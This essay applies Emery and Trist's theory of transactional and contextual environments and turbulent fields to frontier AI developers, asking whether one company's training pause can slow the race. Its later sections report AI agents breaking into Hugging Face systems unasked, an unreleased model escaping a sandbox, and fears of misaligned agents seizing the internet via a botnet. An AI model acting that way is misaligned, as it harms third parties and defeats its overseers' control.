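# Whether a single AI developer can shape its environment in a turbulent competitive field

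## The question and the two parts of an organization's environment

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though nothing obliged its rivals to wait too. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how far an AI system behaves as people intend.

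Students of organizations have long asked how much an organization can change its surroundings. A theory that grew out of the work of two psychologists, Fred Emery and Eric Trist, in the 1960s divides those surroundings into two parts. The transactional environment consists of the parties an organization deals with and can influence by doing so, such as rivals, customers, suppliers, staff and regulators. The contextual environment consists of wider processes that affect the organization but that it can't influence alone. Emery and Trist also argued that under some conditions, which they called a turbulent field, no organization is large enough to secure its position by its own direct actions. If AI development is such a field, Anthropic's six weeks may change little outside Anthropic; otherwise, one careful company might slow a race or raise safety standards across an industry.

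### The companies in the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Three American companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

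All of them need chips, capital, staff, customers and the tolerance of governments, but they get these from different places. Google comes closest to supplying itself. It designs its own AI chips, though a Taiwanese manufacturer makes them, and its advertising profits pay for its research. Meta also relies on advertising profits, and it has bought most of its chips from Nvidia. OpenAI grew on Microsoft's money and data centers, and it earns much of its revenue from ChatGPT subscribers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has bought much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so one of its suppliers is also a rival. It has also just gained many new shareholders through its stock market debut on November 19, which raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay. xAI has depended on Musk's ability to raise money. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund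 and Moonshot depends on outside investment, but a lack of chips probably constrains both more than a lack of money, since US export controls limit what they can buy.

Skilled staff are scarce for everybody. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists talent among the things the companies were racing for, along with the best models and the best test scores. As for governments, Siegler noted in August 2026 that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. Chinese developers already need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public.

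Race dynamics are the pressures that make each developer go faster, or take less care, because others may overtake it. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay loses about half of that lead. Every extra week of testing therefore shortens its lead, even if everyone in the company thinks the testing worthwhile. Siegler drew a comparison with the yellow flag in Formula 1, which requires all drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking, so that no driver loses places by slowing down. He added that AI companies had no formal agreement of that kind.

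A safety norm is a practice that developers expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. One example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023, before any law required them to.

### Four kinds of link

Emery and Trist worked together at the Tavistock Institute in London, which a group of wartime army psychiatrists and psychologists had set up to continue their work in peacetime. *Reframing Systems Thinking for Systems Changes* (Ing and Metcalf, 2023) traces the theory to projects of the late 1950s with an aircraft engine maker, the National Farmers' Union and a subsidiary of Unilever. In each project, the researchers found themselves studying changes around the organization as well as inside it.

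The existing theory had a gap at that point. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had described living things as open systems, which survive by taking in material from their surroundings, transforming it and sending other material out. Emery and Trist (1965), in *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, objected that his account covers the exchanges and leaves out whatever happens within the surroundings themselves. They proposed that anyone who wants to understand an organization needs some knowledge of four kinds of link. In their notation L stands for a connection that may follow a regular law, 1 for the organization and 2 for its environment. The AI examples here are new:

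- L11 covers links inside the organization. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and that was a matter between the company and its own teams.
- L12 covers the organization's action on its environment, such as cutting a price or lobbying a senator. Ing and Metcalf gloss this as planning.
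- L21 covers the environment's action on the organization. A supplier raises the price of chips, or a researcher leaves for a competitor. Ing and Metcalf's gloss is learning.
- L22 covers links between one part of the environment and another. A rival signs a contract with a chip supplier, or an accident at one company leads a legislature to regulate all of them.

Emery and Trist call L22 the causal texture of the environment, meaning the way the environment's parts are linked to each other, independently of the organization in it. They treat it separately because it may follow its own laws. In their example of a javelin thrower, the concepts that connect the aim with the throw cannot describe the javelin's flight, which depends on the weather.

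Merrelyn Emery, who worked with Fred Emery on the later theory, recalls in *Fifty Years On* (2026) that the first big conference audience for the 1965 paper, in 1963, met it with dead silence and no questions. The paper had more than 7,000 citations by 2026, though Fred Emery considered it "much cited, little used". She also records that the paper allowed different organizations to have different L22 environments, whereas by 1977 he treated L22 as one global field. On that later view, Anthropic and DeepSeek share the same L22 and differ only in their exchanges with it. This is harder to accept for some links than for others, since a dispute between two American agencies may barely affect DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

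### Where the word "contextual" comes from

The 1965 paper uses "transactional" for the exchanges L12 and L21 taken together, and its first sentence mentions the "environmental contexts" of organizations, but the phrase "contextual environment" does not occur in it. Trist was using the phrase by about 1980, though it is unclear who used it first. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, credit the distinction to Emery and Trist and its fuller development to a 1996 book on scenarios by Kees van der Heijden. That seems fair, since the idea is in the 1965 paper and the vocabulary settled later. Ing, who has spent years on the history of systems thinking, admitted in *Causal texture, contextualism, contextural* (2020) that neither "causal texture" nor "contextual environment" had been entirely clear to him.

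Ramírez and colleagues use the two terms as a practical tool in a method of scenario planning developed at Oxford. They draw two circles around an organization. The inner one holds the actors it does business with, and the outer one holds factors beyond its direct influence. Planners then write a few plausible stories about how the outer circle might transform the inner one, without assigning them probabilities. Managers at Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, wrote three such stories about the year 2040. Anyone who proposed an investment afterwards had to show how it would fare in each story, and the company rejected proposals that didn't show this.

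Rolls-Royce was preparing for its contextual environment and did not try to change it. A developer that hopes to slow the AI race has the more ambitious aim of moving a factor into its transactional environment, which means gaining influence over something it previously had to take as given. If the contextual environment is defined as whatever an organization cannot influence alone, then by definition no developer can influence it alone. The open question is which factors really belong there, and whether any of them can move into the transactional environment.

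### Sorting what surrounds an AI developer

The Oxford diagram puts clients, investors, suppliers, competitors, employees and regulators in the inner circle. Legislation, technology, geopolitical trends and social values go in the outer one. A similar sorting for a frontier developer in the United States might look like this:

| Factor | Who decides it | Part of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quantity of the chips it buys | The developer and its suppliers | Transactional |
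| Willingness of investors to fund it | Investors | Transactional |
| Whether researchers join or leave | The researchers | Transactional |
| Security that large customers demand | Those customers | Transactional |
| A rival's release date | The rival | Transactional, doubtfully |
| Chip export rules | Governments, above all that of the United States | Contextual, doubtfully |
| Public opinion of AI | Nobody in particular | Contextual, doubtfully |
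| Rate of algorithmic progress | Researchers in many companies and universities | Contextual, doubtfully |
| Interest rates | Central banks and financial markets | Contextual |
| Rivalry between the United States and China | The two governments | Contextual |

A developer's rivals are part of its transactional environment, because it deals with them, if only by hiring their staff and undercutting their prices. But no contract between them covers a rival's release date, and any influence the developer has over that date may work in only one direction. An early release gives the rival a reason to hurry, but a late one gives it no obvious reason to wait. This is partly because much of what settles the date passes between the rival and its own investors, suppliers and customers. In the L notation those links are L22, even if the developer deals with all the same parties. The notation therefore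 doesn't quite match the idea of a transactional environment, since a company can belong to another's transactional environment while most of its decisions are beyond the other's influence.

Where chip export rules belong in the Oxford diagram depends on the developer. The diagram puts regulators inside and legislation outside, and the rules fall between the two. An American developer can lobby the agency that writes them, though its lobbying may not outweigh arguments about national security. DeepSeek has no such access, so the same rules are much more clearly contextual for a Chinese developer.

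Technology is in the outer circle of the diagram, which is reasonable for a maker of jet engines wondering about the digital world of 2040. But a frontier AI developer produces some of the technology itself. A discovery at Anthropic or OpenAI, for example, adds directly to algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. A developer that contributes to the rate of progress is still far from controlling it. If one leading developer stopped its research, the others would carry on, perhaps more slowly, though it is hard to say by how much.

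Public opinion poses a different problem. A developer can change what people think of AI by having a serious accident, but that would not count as influence over its environment, because influence has to mean changing a factor in roughly the intended direction. Companies try to persuade the public, but so do their critics, and each company's products affect the reputation of all the others.

Fred Emery, who founded the theory, drew the line between the two parts differently. In a recollection that Ing and Metcalf quote, he counted customers, the labor force and legislators as the "broader environment", which was changing the "task environments" of the companies he studied. The Oxford authors place clients and employees in the inner part. Since the theory's founder and its later users disagree about customers, the line has to be drawn case by case, from evidence of influence rather than from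 a list of types of party.

### Three questions for every case

Such evidence comes from asking who decides the matter, whether the actor's conduct changed that decision, and whether the change lasted once keeping it required sacrifices.

Asking who makes the decisions lets us use evidence to assess a vague aim such as slowing the AI race. Nobody sets the speed of the race directly. Managers at OpenAI decide when OpenAI trains a model, investors decide whether to fund it, and officials decide whether to allow its release. Anyone who wants a slower race has to change what some of these people do.

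Asking whether the actor's conduct changed the decision guards against mistaking coincidence for influence. Two companies that slow down in the same year may have influenced each other, or they may have had separate reasons. For example, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after one of its own unreleased models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system.

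Sacrifice matters here because a company can often support rules for everyone without giving up a day of its own training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI was echoing the call for guardrails. Such support starts to count as a lasting change when keeping to it means letting a competitor go ahead.

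## Why the theory says one organization cannot master a turbulent field

Emery and Trist reached their conclusion about turbulent fields by first describing three simpler environments, each with more closely linked parts than the one before. All four are ideal types, simplified models that no real case fits exactly, and Emery and Trist expected most organizations to face a mixture of them.

### The four environments

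In a placid randomized environment, good things and dangers change little and are scattered at random. The economist Herbert Simon pictured an animal crossing a bare surface with a few small heaps of food. One heap gives no clue to where the next one is, so the animal can do no better than take what is near and learn by trial and error. Strategy and tactics are the same there, and even a very small organization can survive. Fred Emery's *The Next Thirty Years* (1967) cites Simon's finding that seeing a third farther helps the animal more than carrying a third more reserves.

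A placid clustered environment is just as stable, but its resources and dangers are arranged in patterns, so finding one thing can help an organization predict where others are. A prospector who finds gold dust in a stream, for example, has a reason to look uphill. Strategy becomes useful because pursuing the nearest reward may lead into danger, while a difficult route may lead to a rich location. An organization does best by identifying the good locations and concentrating its resources on reaching one. Emery and Trist thought that organizations in this environment would tend to become large and centralized. According to Merrelyn Emery, later research didn't confirm this. She places most societies before the Industrial Revolution in the clustered type and describes them as largely egalitarian.

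The environment becomes disturbed-reactive when several similar organizations want the same location and each knows that the others know about it. Economists would call this an oligopoly. Success there depends on what Emery and Trist call operations, a term they took from German and Soviet military theory. An operation is a campaign of planned moves, expected reactions and countermoves, in which a company decides which response it wants from its rival and tries to provoke it. The military term reflects the paper's origins, which Fred Emery (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced to his interest in how armies should organize their divisions for a nuclear battlefield.

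Because the good locations are contested, a company in this environment aims for the power to move at will. Fred Emery gave the example of a business that sets goals for profitability instead of profit. He warned that a company aiming for a fixed position, such as a percentage of the market, can misread its daily progress, since a rival may be giving way for now and saving its resources for a better product. Emery and Trist wrote that "one has to know when not to fight to the death," since rivals can sometimes find stability only by coming to terms.

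In a turbulent field, the ground moves as well as the organizations on it, whereas in these three environments only the organizations move. Fred Emery's clearest example is fishing. Fleets compete as if the supply of fish were fixed, catch too many, and the fish population collapses. No fleet planned the collapse, and no fleet can deal with it by outmaneuvering another. *The vortical environment* (Baburoglu, 1988) later added a fifth type, in which stalemate and dogmatism freeze the whole field. Fred Emery had considered something similar in 1967 but left it aside because he could not imagine anyone adapting to it.

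### Where turbulence comes from

Emery and Trist attribute turbulence to three trends. One is that organizations competing in disturbed-reactive conditions grow so large that their actions start processes in the environment that nobody intended. Emery and Trist compare this to soldiers marching in step over a bridge, who together can make it sway although each is only walking.

Business also becomes more closely tied to the rest of society. Companies face more legislation and regulation, and the effects of what they do may grow as they spread instead of fading. For example, when Dutch producers added a chemical to margarine to stop it spattering in the pan, they caused a crisis in the whole national margarine market. Fred Emery, who tells this story, noted that the opposite also happens, as a company can invest heavily in a kind of advertising and find that the public has come to disapprove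 of it.

The remaining trend is reliance on research and development to keep up with competitors, so the environment never stops changing. Fred Emery thought this reliance also changed how the public assigns blame. Choices that once seemed to come from the market now look like the company's own, so the public may blame a company for developing technology in a way that suited the company but harmed the economy.

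In 1967 Fred Emery extended the list to include faster communication, which leaves so little time between action and reaction that a system can keep overshooting and correcting itself. His 1977 book, *Futures We Are In*, has a section on bureaucratization as a fifth contributor. He had never been sure of the list, and wrote in 1967 that the trends were "perhaps not even the significant part" of the picture.

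Merrelyn Emery reports that he eventually found all these explanations unsatisfactory and argued instead that two assumptions behind hierarchical authority had collapsed. Wartime productivity had discredited the belief that there was not enough to go around, and the hydrogen bomb had discredited the belief that people must subordinate themselves to the nation state and its wars. In his account, people then stopped deferring to authority, and societies around the world fell into turmoil.

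That is a very different theory, because size, regulation and research can affect one industry far more than another, whereas a general loss of faith in authority would reach all of them. The three trends are therefore more useful for judging a particular industry. But their author gave them up as an explanation, so finding all three in an industry is only weak evidence that its field is turbulent. Important changes that no competitor's moves account for would be better evidence.

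### A factory for peas

The canning company in the 1965 paper had about 65 percent of the British market for its main product, a share that had been fairly stable since before the war. Emery and Trist say only that the product was a vegetable, but the Open University's *Systems in action*, a teaching version of the case, identifies it as peas. The company expected to keep its position and persuaded its parent group to spend several million pounds on an automated factory that was economical only for long runs of the traditional product.

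While the factory was going up, the last postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended. Cans became cheap, and a number of small firms started canning imported fruit, which had a growing market. Fruit is seasonal, so these firms wanted something to can in winter. They found it in crops that growers couldn't sell for freezing. Freezing requires a very even crop, and growers in the United States, where frozen peas already sold well, had large quantities that were unsuitable for freezing but good for canning. They had been selling these as animal feed, and the small canners offered a better but still low price.

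Meanwhile, more British shoppers could afford frozen peas, and the new supermarket chains wanted cheap canned ones to sell under their own names. The small canners could supply these cheaply because they had cheap peas and no marketing costs. Within three years, retailers' own brands grew from under 1 percent of the market to over 50 percent, so the company's share must have fallen from 65 percent to less than half.

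The company's new factory could not switch to other products until the company found some that would sell in large volumes, and it lacked the staff and money for the research. Managers first put huge effort into defending the traditional product. The board then split over whether to supply the cheap unbranded market, and the parent group stepped in. After many changes of management, the company slowly recovered with a very different range of products.

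Nearly every step in this story links one part of the environment to another, the kind of link that Emery and Trist write as L22. Trouble with a frozen crop in America reached a British factory through fruit canners and supermarkets, neither of which had set out to attack the factory.

### A union of 200,000 farmers

The National Farmers Union was stronger in its field than the canning company was in its own. More than 200,000 of the 250,000 farmers in England and Wales belonged to it, and it negotiated price supports with the government every year. It went to the researchers with what looked like a communication problem, because headquarters seemed out of touch with the county branches.

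Emery and Trist concluded that the source of the trouble was outside the union. For two decades, war or the threat of it had made home-grown food a national priority. Nuclear weapons undermined this policy, presumably because nobody expected a nuclear war to last long enough for a blockade to matter. The union had owed its unity to the generous support farmers received under the policy. Once that support was in doubt, small family farms on poor land no longer had the same interests as large mechanized ones. Meanwhile, a few giant firms now supplied almost all the fertilizer, machinery and seed. A few others dominated food processing and distribution, and farmers increasingly depended on contracts that suited the buyers.

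Any workable solution required most farmers to give the union some control over what they produced, to what standard, and how they sold it, and farmers hated the idea. Emery and Trist described progress as slow and full of conflict. Britain's possible entry into the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, complicated it further.

### The argument step by step

Emery and Trist concluded that in a turbulent field individual organizations, however large, "cannot expect to adapt successfully simply through their own direct actions". They don't set out the argument formally, but it seems to need four premises:

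1. Some of the changes that matter most to an organization come from links between other parts of its environment, which it does not control.
2. These links are so dense that the organization cannot foresee where the effects of its own actions will end up.
3. An organization that cannot foresee the effects of its actions cannot use them to secure its position.
4. Neither greater size nor an agreement with rivals gets around this.

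The pea company's history is good evidence that decisive changes can start outside an organization's own dealings. The company had no influence over the end of steel controls or the rise of frozen food. Still, an economist could describe much of the story as the entry of cheaper competitors, without assuming a new kind of environment. Emery and Trist present the company as being in transition, with turbulent features only beginning to matter, so the case is not a clear example of a turbulent field.

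The best support for the idea that dense links prevent foresight is theoretical. Fred Emery took the argument from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, who studied systems that adapt by changing their settings until something works. Ashby argued that a large, richly connected system of this kind would take impractically long to adapt.

Suppose an organization has to get ten things right, and each attempt at one of them has a one in two chance of succeeding. If the ten are independent, the organization can work on them one at a time, which takes about 20 attempts on average. If changing any of them upsets the others, all ten have to succeed in the same attempt, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. With twenty things to get right, the averages rise to 40 and about a million.

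Ashby thought environments like this were uncommon, because most parts of the natural world barely affect each other. Emery and Trist replied that human societies had been increasingly like this since the first settlements. Both could be right about different things, even within one industry. Mintzberg's *That's not "turbulence," Chicken Little, it's really opportunity* (1994) objected that calling an environment permanently turbulent is as silly as calling it permanently stable, since every environment changes in some dimensions and stays stable in others.

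Mintzberg's objection weakens later versions of the theory more than the 1965 paper, which allowed for mixtures of environment types. Merrelyn Emery dates the turbulent environment from 1953 and treats it as worldwide, but she thinks its uncertainty has eased since the mid-1980s. Her evidence is rather indirect: people in her planning workshops began to argue less about what future they wanted. If Mintzberg is right, an organization might be quite effective in one matter while being helpless in another that same year.

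The premise about foresight seems the weakest. An organization doesn't need to predict the effects of its actions if it can arrange to do tolerably well whatever happens. The pea company could have built a factory that handled several products. Fred Emery wrote that an organization can diversify until the fate of any one product hardly matters to it, but he counted this as a passive defense against complexity. He wanted people to change their circumstances so that new responses would become possible, as someone does by lighting a fire.

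Whether the claim is believable depends on what "adapt successfully" means. If it means surviving, Emery and Trist's own case counts against it, because the pea company survived through its own efforts and those of its parent group. But the company lost the market in which its position had been secure, and it could not bring that market back. The claim is much more believable if it means that one organization cannot hold the field steady or steer it by acting directly. This second meaning is also the one that matters to an AI developer hoping to slow a race.

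The pea company supports even this version less than it might seem to. Emery and Trist write that an able but traditional management did not recognize the change "until it was too late", which implies that recognizing it earlier would have helped. Managers who had seen the pattern two years sooner could have bought up the cheap American peas and offered supermarkets own-label cans before the small canners did. This would have influenced suppliers, customers and rivals, all in the company's transactional environment, though it would not have stopped people from buying frozen peas. But the managers tried none of this in time, so nobody can say how far their influence might have reached. A proper test would need a company that saw the change coming, acted early and still failed.

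The farmers' union is better evidence about the effect of size, though it had less power than its membership suggests. Four out of five farmers belonged, yet the union could not tell them what to grow, and their refusal to give it that power was one of the main obstacles. A single company that owned 80 percent of the farmland could have given the order. The case may therefore show that a loose association cannot act like a company, rather than that size is not enough. Direct action had also worked for the union before. Its bargaining had protected farmers from market swings for two decades, as long as the government had its own reasons to agree.

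Fred Emery wrote that collusion among rivals could not ensure stability in a turbulent field. For example, if all the established pea canners had agreed to hold their prices, the fruit canners would have been outside the agreement and would have undercut them.

Two cases are too few to support a claim about every organization, however large. Emery and Trist mention similar experiences with hospitals, prisons, and educational and political organizations, but they give no details and describe no organization that did well in a turbulent field. They were unlikely to see successes, since organizations tend to call in researchers when something has gone wrong. The claim can also become circular, because if a company masters its field, a defender of the theory can say the field wasn't turbulent. Avoiding this requires deciding whether a field is turbulent before looking at who succeeded in it.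 The general claim therefore rests mainly on reasoning like Ashby's, and the two cases serve as illustrations.

Emery and Trist deny that an organization can succeed "simply" through its own direct actions, but they don't rule out one organization starting something that others then join.

### Whose fates go together

Which organizations should join together depends on how their fortunes are related. In a disturbed-reactive environment, the fates of similar rivals are somewhat negatively correlated, so one tends to lose what another gains. They can reach an accommodation, such as a truce on prices, but not much more. For turbulent fields, Emery and Trist recommend relationships among dissimilar organizations whose fates are positively correlated, so that they tend to do well or badly together. A pea grower, a can maker and a supermarket all suffer if the public stops trusting canned food.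 None of them can take over the others' work, whereas one canner can easily replace another. Emery and Trist therefore propose shared values and an "organizational matrix" of different kinds of organization rather than a cartel.

Emery and Trist give no formula for this, but a simple one shows what the contrast depends on. Let A's results in a given year be c + s and B's be c − s, where c is the effect of events that affect both alike, such as a food scare, and s is the effect of whatever one takes from the other, such as a customer. If c and s vary independently, the covariance of the two results is Var(c) − Var(s), where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something varies. The fates of A and B are therefore positively correlated when c varies more than s, and negatively correlated when it varies less.

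The formula does not require A and B to be different kinds of organization, and Fred Emery's own example suggests they need not be. The fishing fleets are similar and compete for the same fish, but a collapse of the fish population ruins them all. The farmers and the food processors were dissimilar, yet the processors used their contracts to gain at the farmers' expense. Similarity is a poor guide to whether organizations share a fate. If turbulence makes shared shocks larger, even close rivals may come to have positively correlated fates. For example, two AI developers compete for customers and researchers, but a serious accident at either could bring restrictions on both.

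A shared fate is not enough to make organizations cooperate. If ten equal fleets fish the same stock, a fleet that catches an extra ton keeps all the income from it but bears only about a tenth of the damage to the stock. Each fleet therefore has a reason to keep fishing, even when all ten would be better off catching less. A fleet that stops on its own gives up its whole income, and the other nine may catch the fish it leaves.

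## Whether AI development is a turbulent field

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models and watch one another closely. This looks like an oligopoly, which Emery and Trist would call a disturbed-reactive environment. It might also be a turbulent field, in which important changes come from the surroundings as well as from competitors' moves. Emery and Trist noted that rivals in an oligopoly can sometimes reach agreements, so if the AI race is only a rivalry, a few companies could agree to slow it, provided the law allowed it. In a turbulent field, such an agreement would leave much of the problem unsolved, because it would not bind everyone whose actions matter.

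The word "turbulent" can mislead. Fred Emery had wanted to number the four environments, but Trist persuaded him that people needed descriptive labels. Emery later wrote that "turbulent" had caught the eye, "if not much more". *Planning and strategising during turbulence* (Hichert, 2009) separates the word's everyday meaning (uncertain, complex and quickly changing) from its technical one. AI development is clearly turbulent in the everyday sense, but so is a price war, which ends when the competitors stop cutting prices, so the everyday sense doesn't settle whether the technical term applies.

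### Measuring an unstable industry

In 1984 the management researchers Gregory Dess and Donald Beard tried to replace such labels with numbers. Using data on 52 American manufacturing industries, they reduced a longer list of environmental traits, including turbulence, to three dimensions. Munificence is how well an environment supports growth. Dynamism is how unpredictably it changes. Complexity is how many different things an organization has to deal with. They measured complexity indirectly, by how far an industry's sales, staff and plants were concentrated in a few regions.

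Munificence and dynamism can be calculated from a straight line fitted to an industry's sales over about five years. Munificence is the slope of the line divided by average sales. Dynamism is the typical distance of the yearly figures from the line, divided by average sales. An industry with sales of 100, 140, 90, 150 and 120 scores about 0.04 for munificence and 0.23 for dynamism.

This method can give steady exponential growth a high dynamism score, which matters for AI. Suppose an industry's sales multiply by exactly 2.5 every year. Its growth is perfectly predictable, but a straight line fits the curve badly, so the industry scores about 0.62 for dynamism, far more than the erratic one. Using the logarithm of sales would correct this. Harris (2004), in *Organizational Task Environments*, found a related problem when he tested the three dimensions on a large new sample and they were not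 clearly distinct from one another.

They have remained in use nonetheless. Corrêa Porto, Ledur Brito and colleagues (2009), in *Ambientes organizacionais*, found the same three dimensions in data on 466 American manufacturing industries from 1997 to 2002. They sorted the industries into five groups, and 380 fell into two groups that were close to average on all three dimensions. Only 35 industries stood out for dynamism, and their companies tended to be large and have fairly low profits.

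None of these numbers shows where a change came from. Sales can swing because two rivals keep undercutting each other or because the public has turned against the product, and the numbers look the same in both cases. A high dynamism score is therefore not enough to distinguish a turbulent field from a fierce oligopoly.

### Was competition really becoming less stable?

In the 1990s many business scholars believed that markets in general had become less stable. The strategy professor Richard D'Aveni called this hypercompetition, a condition in which no company could keep an advantage for long. McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003), in *Same as It Ever Was*, tested this on about 114,000 yearly results from the business units of American public companies between 1978 and 1997. If D'Aveni was right, unusually high or low profits should have faded faster in later years, more businesses should have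 left their industries, and industries should have become less stable and less able to support growth.

None of the four trends appeared. A business whose return on assets was 10 percentage points above normal kept about 6.7 points of that advantage a year later, and this figure did not fall steadily over the two decades. The share of businesses leaving their industry each year rose from 6 percent in 1978 to about 15 percent in the mid to late 1980s, fell in the early 1990s, and returned to 15 percent in the last year. Dynamism was highest in 1983–87, and munificence showed no clear pattern.

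Anyone who had stopped collecting data in 1988 would have seen instability rising and might have expected it to continue. McNamara and colleagues suspect that several earlier researchers made this mistake. They also found writers from the 1930s, 1950s and 1970s who each believed change in their own time was exceptionally fast. The present AI boom has lasted about four years, much too short a time to rule out a similar peak.

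Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, repeated the tests on 31 industries that spend heavily on research and again found no general rise in instability. However, a business whose returns were more than two standard deviations above its industry's average had a 73.5 percent chance of staying there for another year in 1978, but only a 31.4 percent chance by 1996. This result rests on 218 observations, and the trend was not statistically significant with a cutoff of three standard deviations. Market leaders, measured by sales, were no more likely to lose their place than before.

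Other researchers disagree about the overall trend. Wiggins and Ruefli, in *Schumpeter's ghost*, found that advantages had become harder to sustain across a broad range of industries. They studied companies that had been top performers for at least ten years, whereas McNamara and colleagues studied companies regardless of performance. Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2021), in *The search for hypercompetition*, found no general rise in hypercompetition among 266 Danish firms between 1980 and 2017.

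These results are evidence against the idea that business as a whole keeps getting more volatile. They can't refute the later version of Emery's theory, because Merrelyn Emery starts the turbulent era in 1953 and every year in these samples falls within it.

### Applying the three trends to AI

Frontier developers are too few and too new for statistics like these, so it makes more sense to ask where particular changes come from. A workable test is to imagine that all the frontier developers made an agreement with one another and kept it. Changes that would then stop come from their rivalry, and the rest come from the field. Emery and Trist give three causes of turbulence that suggest where to look: organizations large enough to set off processes nobody intended, closer ties between business and society, and constant research.

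The growth of computing power is the easiest change to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also reports that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held it. Anthropic also uses a rival's data center, Colossus 1, a former record holder that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

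Most of this building is rivalry, since companies that build because their competitors are building could agree to stop. But the building has begun to depend on outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors, which exposes them to financial markets that none of them controls.

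AI development also depends on public tolerance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If so, a developer can't end it by covering the rise in local electricity prices, as Anthropic has pledged to do. But Amodei has some stake in this explanation, and people who complain about their electricity bills may be worried only about the bills. An agreement to build less would probably calm them, but it would do little for anyone who fears losing a job to AI.

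Lawsuits can also tie the companies to society. Suppose a group of US states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer the suit or settle it, so the suit would be part of its transactional environment. Anthropic and Google would not be parties to the suit. For them it would be a link between a rival and a group of state officials, and a ruling could change what every chatbot maker has to do.

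The pace of releases comes much closer to being set by rivalry alone. The leading American companies are so closely matched that a single release can change their ranking, and they choose their own release dates, largely based on what the others are doing.

Research is harder to classify, because AI now does part of it. Amodei wrote in his essay on policy that within four years models had gone from struggling with single lines of code to producing most of the software at the large AI developers. In September he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He gave no figure for the acceleration, and he was arguing for a slowdown. Still, if he is right, a developer's speed depends more and more on its previous model and less on how many researchers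 it can hire. Each improvement then shortens the wait for the next, even if competitors do nothing.

### One company's accident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI at first treated this mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company later concluded its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and describes the activity as the most severe of its kind that the company had found. Most of it came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

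The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei gave it as one of two reasons he had come to favor slowing the growth of AI capabilities. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In Emery and Trist's notation, the incident is L22 for Anthropic because it took place between a rival and a third company. It still changed what Anthropic's chief executive thought his own company should do.

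On a more modest interpretation, the companies may have been reacting to a shared danger that each would eventually have discovered in its own models. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He may also have found it easier to argue for restraint from a competitor's accident than from his own company's. Even so, neither OpenAI nor its rivals had planned the incident as a competitive move, and an agreement about release dates would not have prevented it, because the main model involved was unreleased.

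A successful product can have effects as wide as an accident's. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" by showing how much danger frontier models posed to computer systems. A bank that had never bought anything from Anthropic suddenly had to worry about the security of its own software. This is fairly close to the example of soldiers making a bridge sway, except that a single company produced the effect.

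### The case for ordinary rivalry

A skeptic could accept all of this and still call the industry an oligopoly whose speed is decided by a few well-known people. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's data, reports that Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the computing power of AI chips, and Google's and Amazon's for most of the rest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) lists only two other designers, AMD and Huawei.

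On this view, "the field" is a vague name for decisions that particular people make. Computing power grows because a few boards approve budgets. Progress speeds up because a few laboratories use their own models for research, and they could stop. Lawsuits and local opposition are common in any large industry, including oil, and don't need a new theory to explain them. Computing power is also becoming more concentrated, which should make an agreement easier to reach. Amodei's own plan partly fits this view, since one of its steps is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress.

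Much of this is right, and a good reason not to call the whole industry turbulent. But an industry is not an oligopoly just because an observer can name everyone involved. An observer could have named the fruit canners, supermarkets and American growers that undid the British pea company, but a truce among the established canners would not have included any of them.

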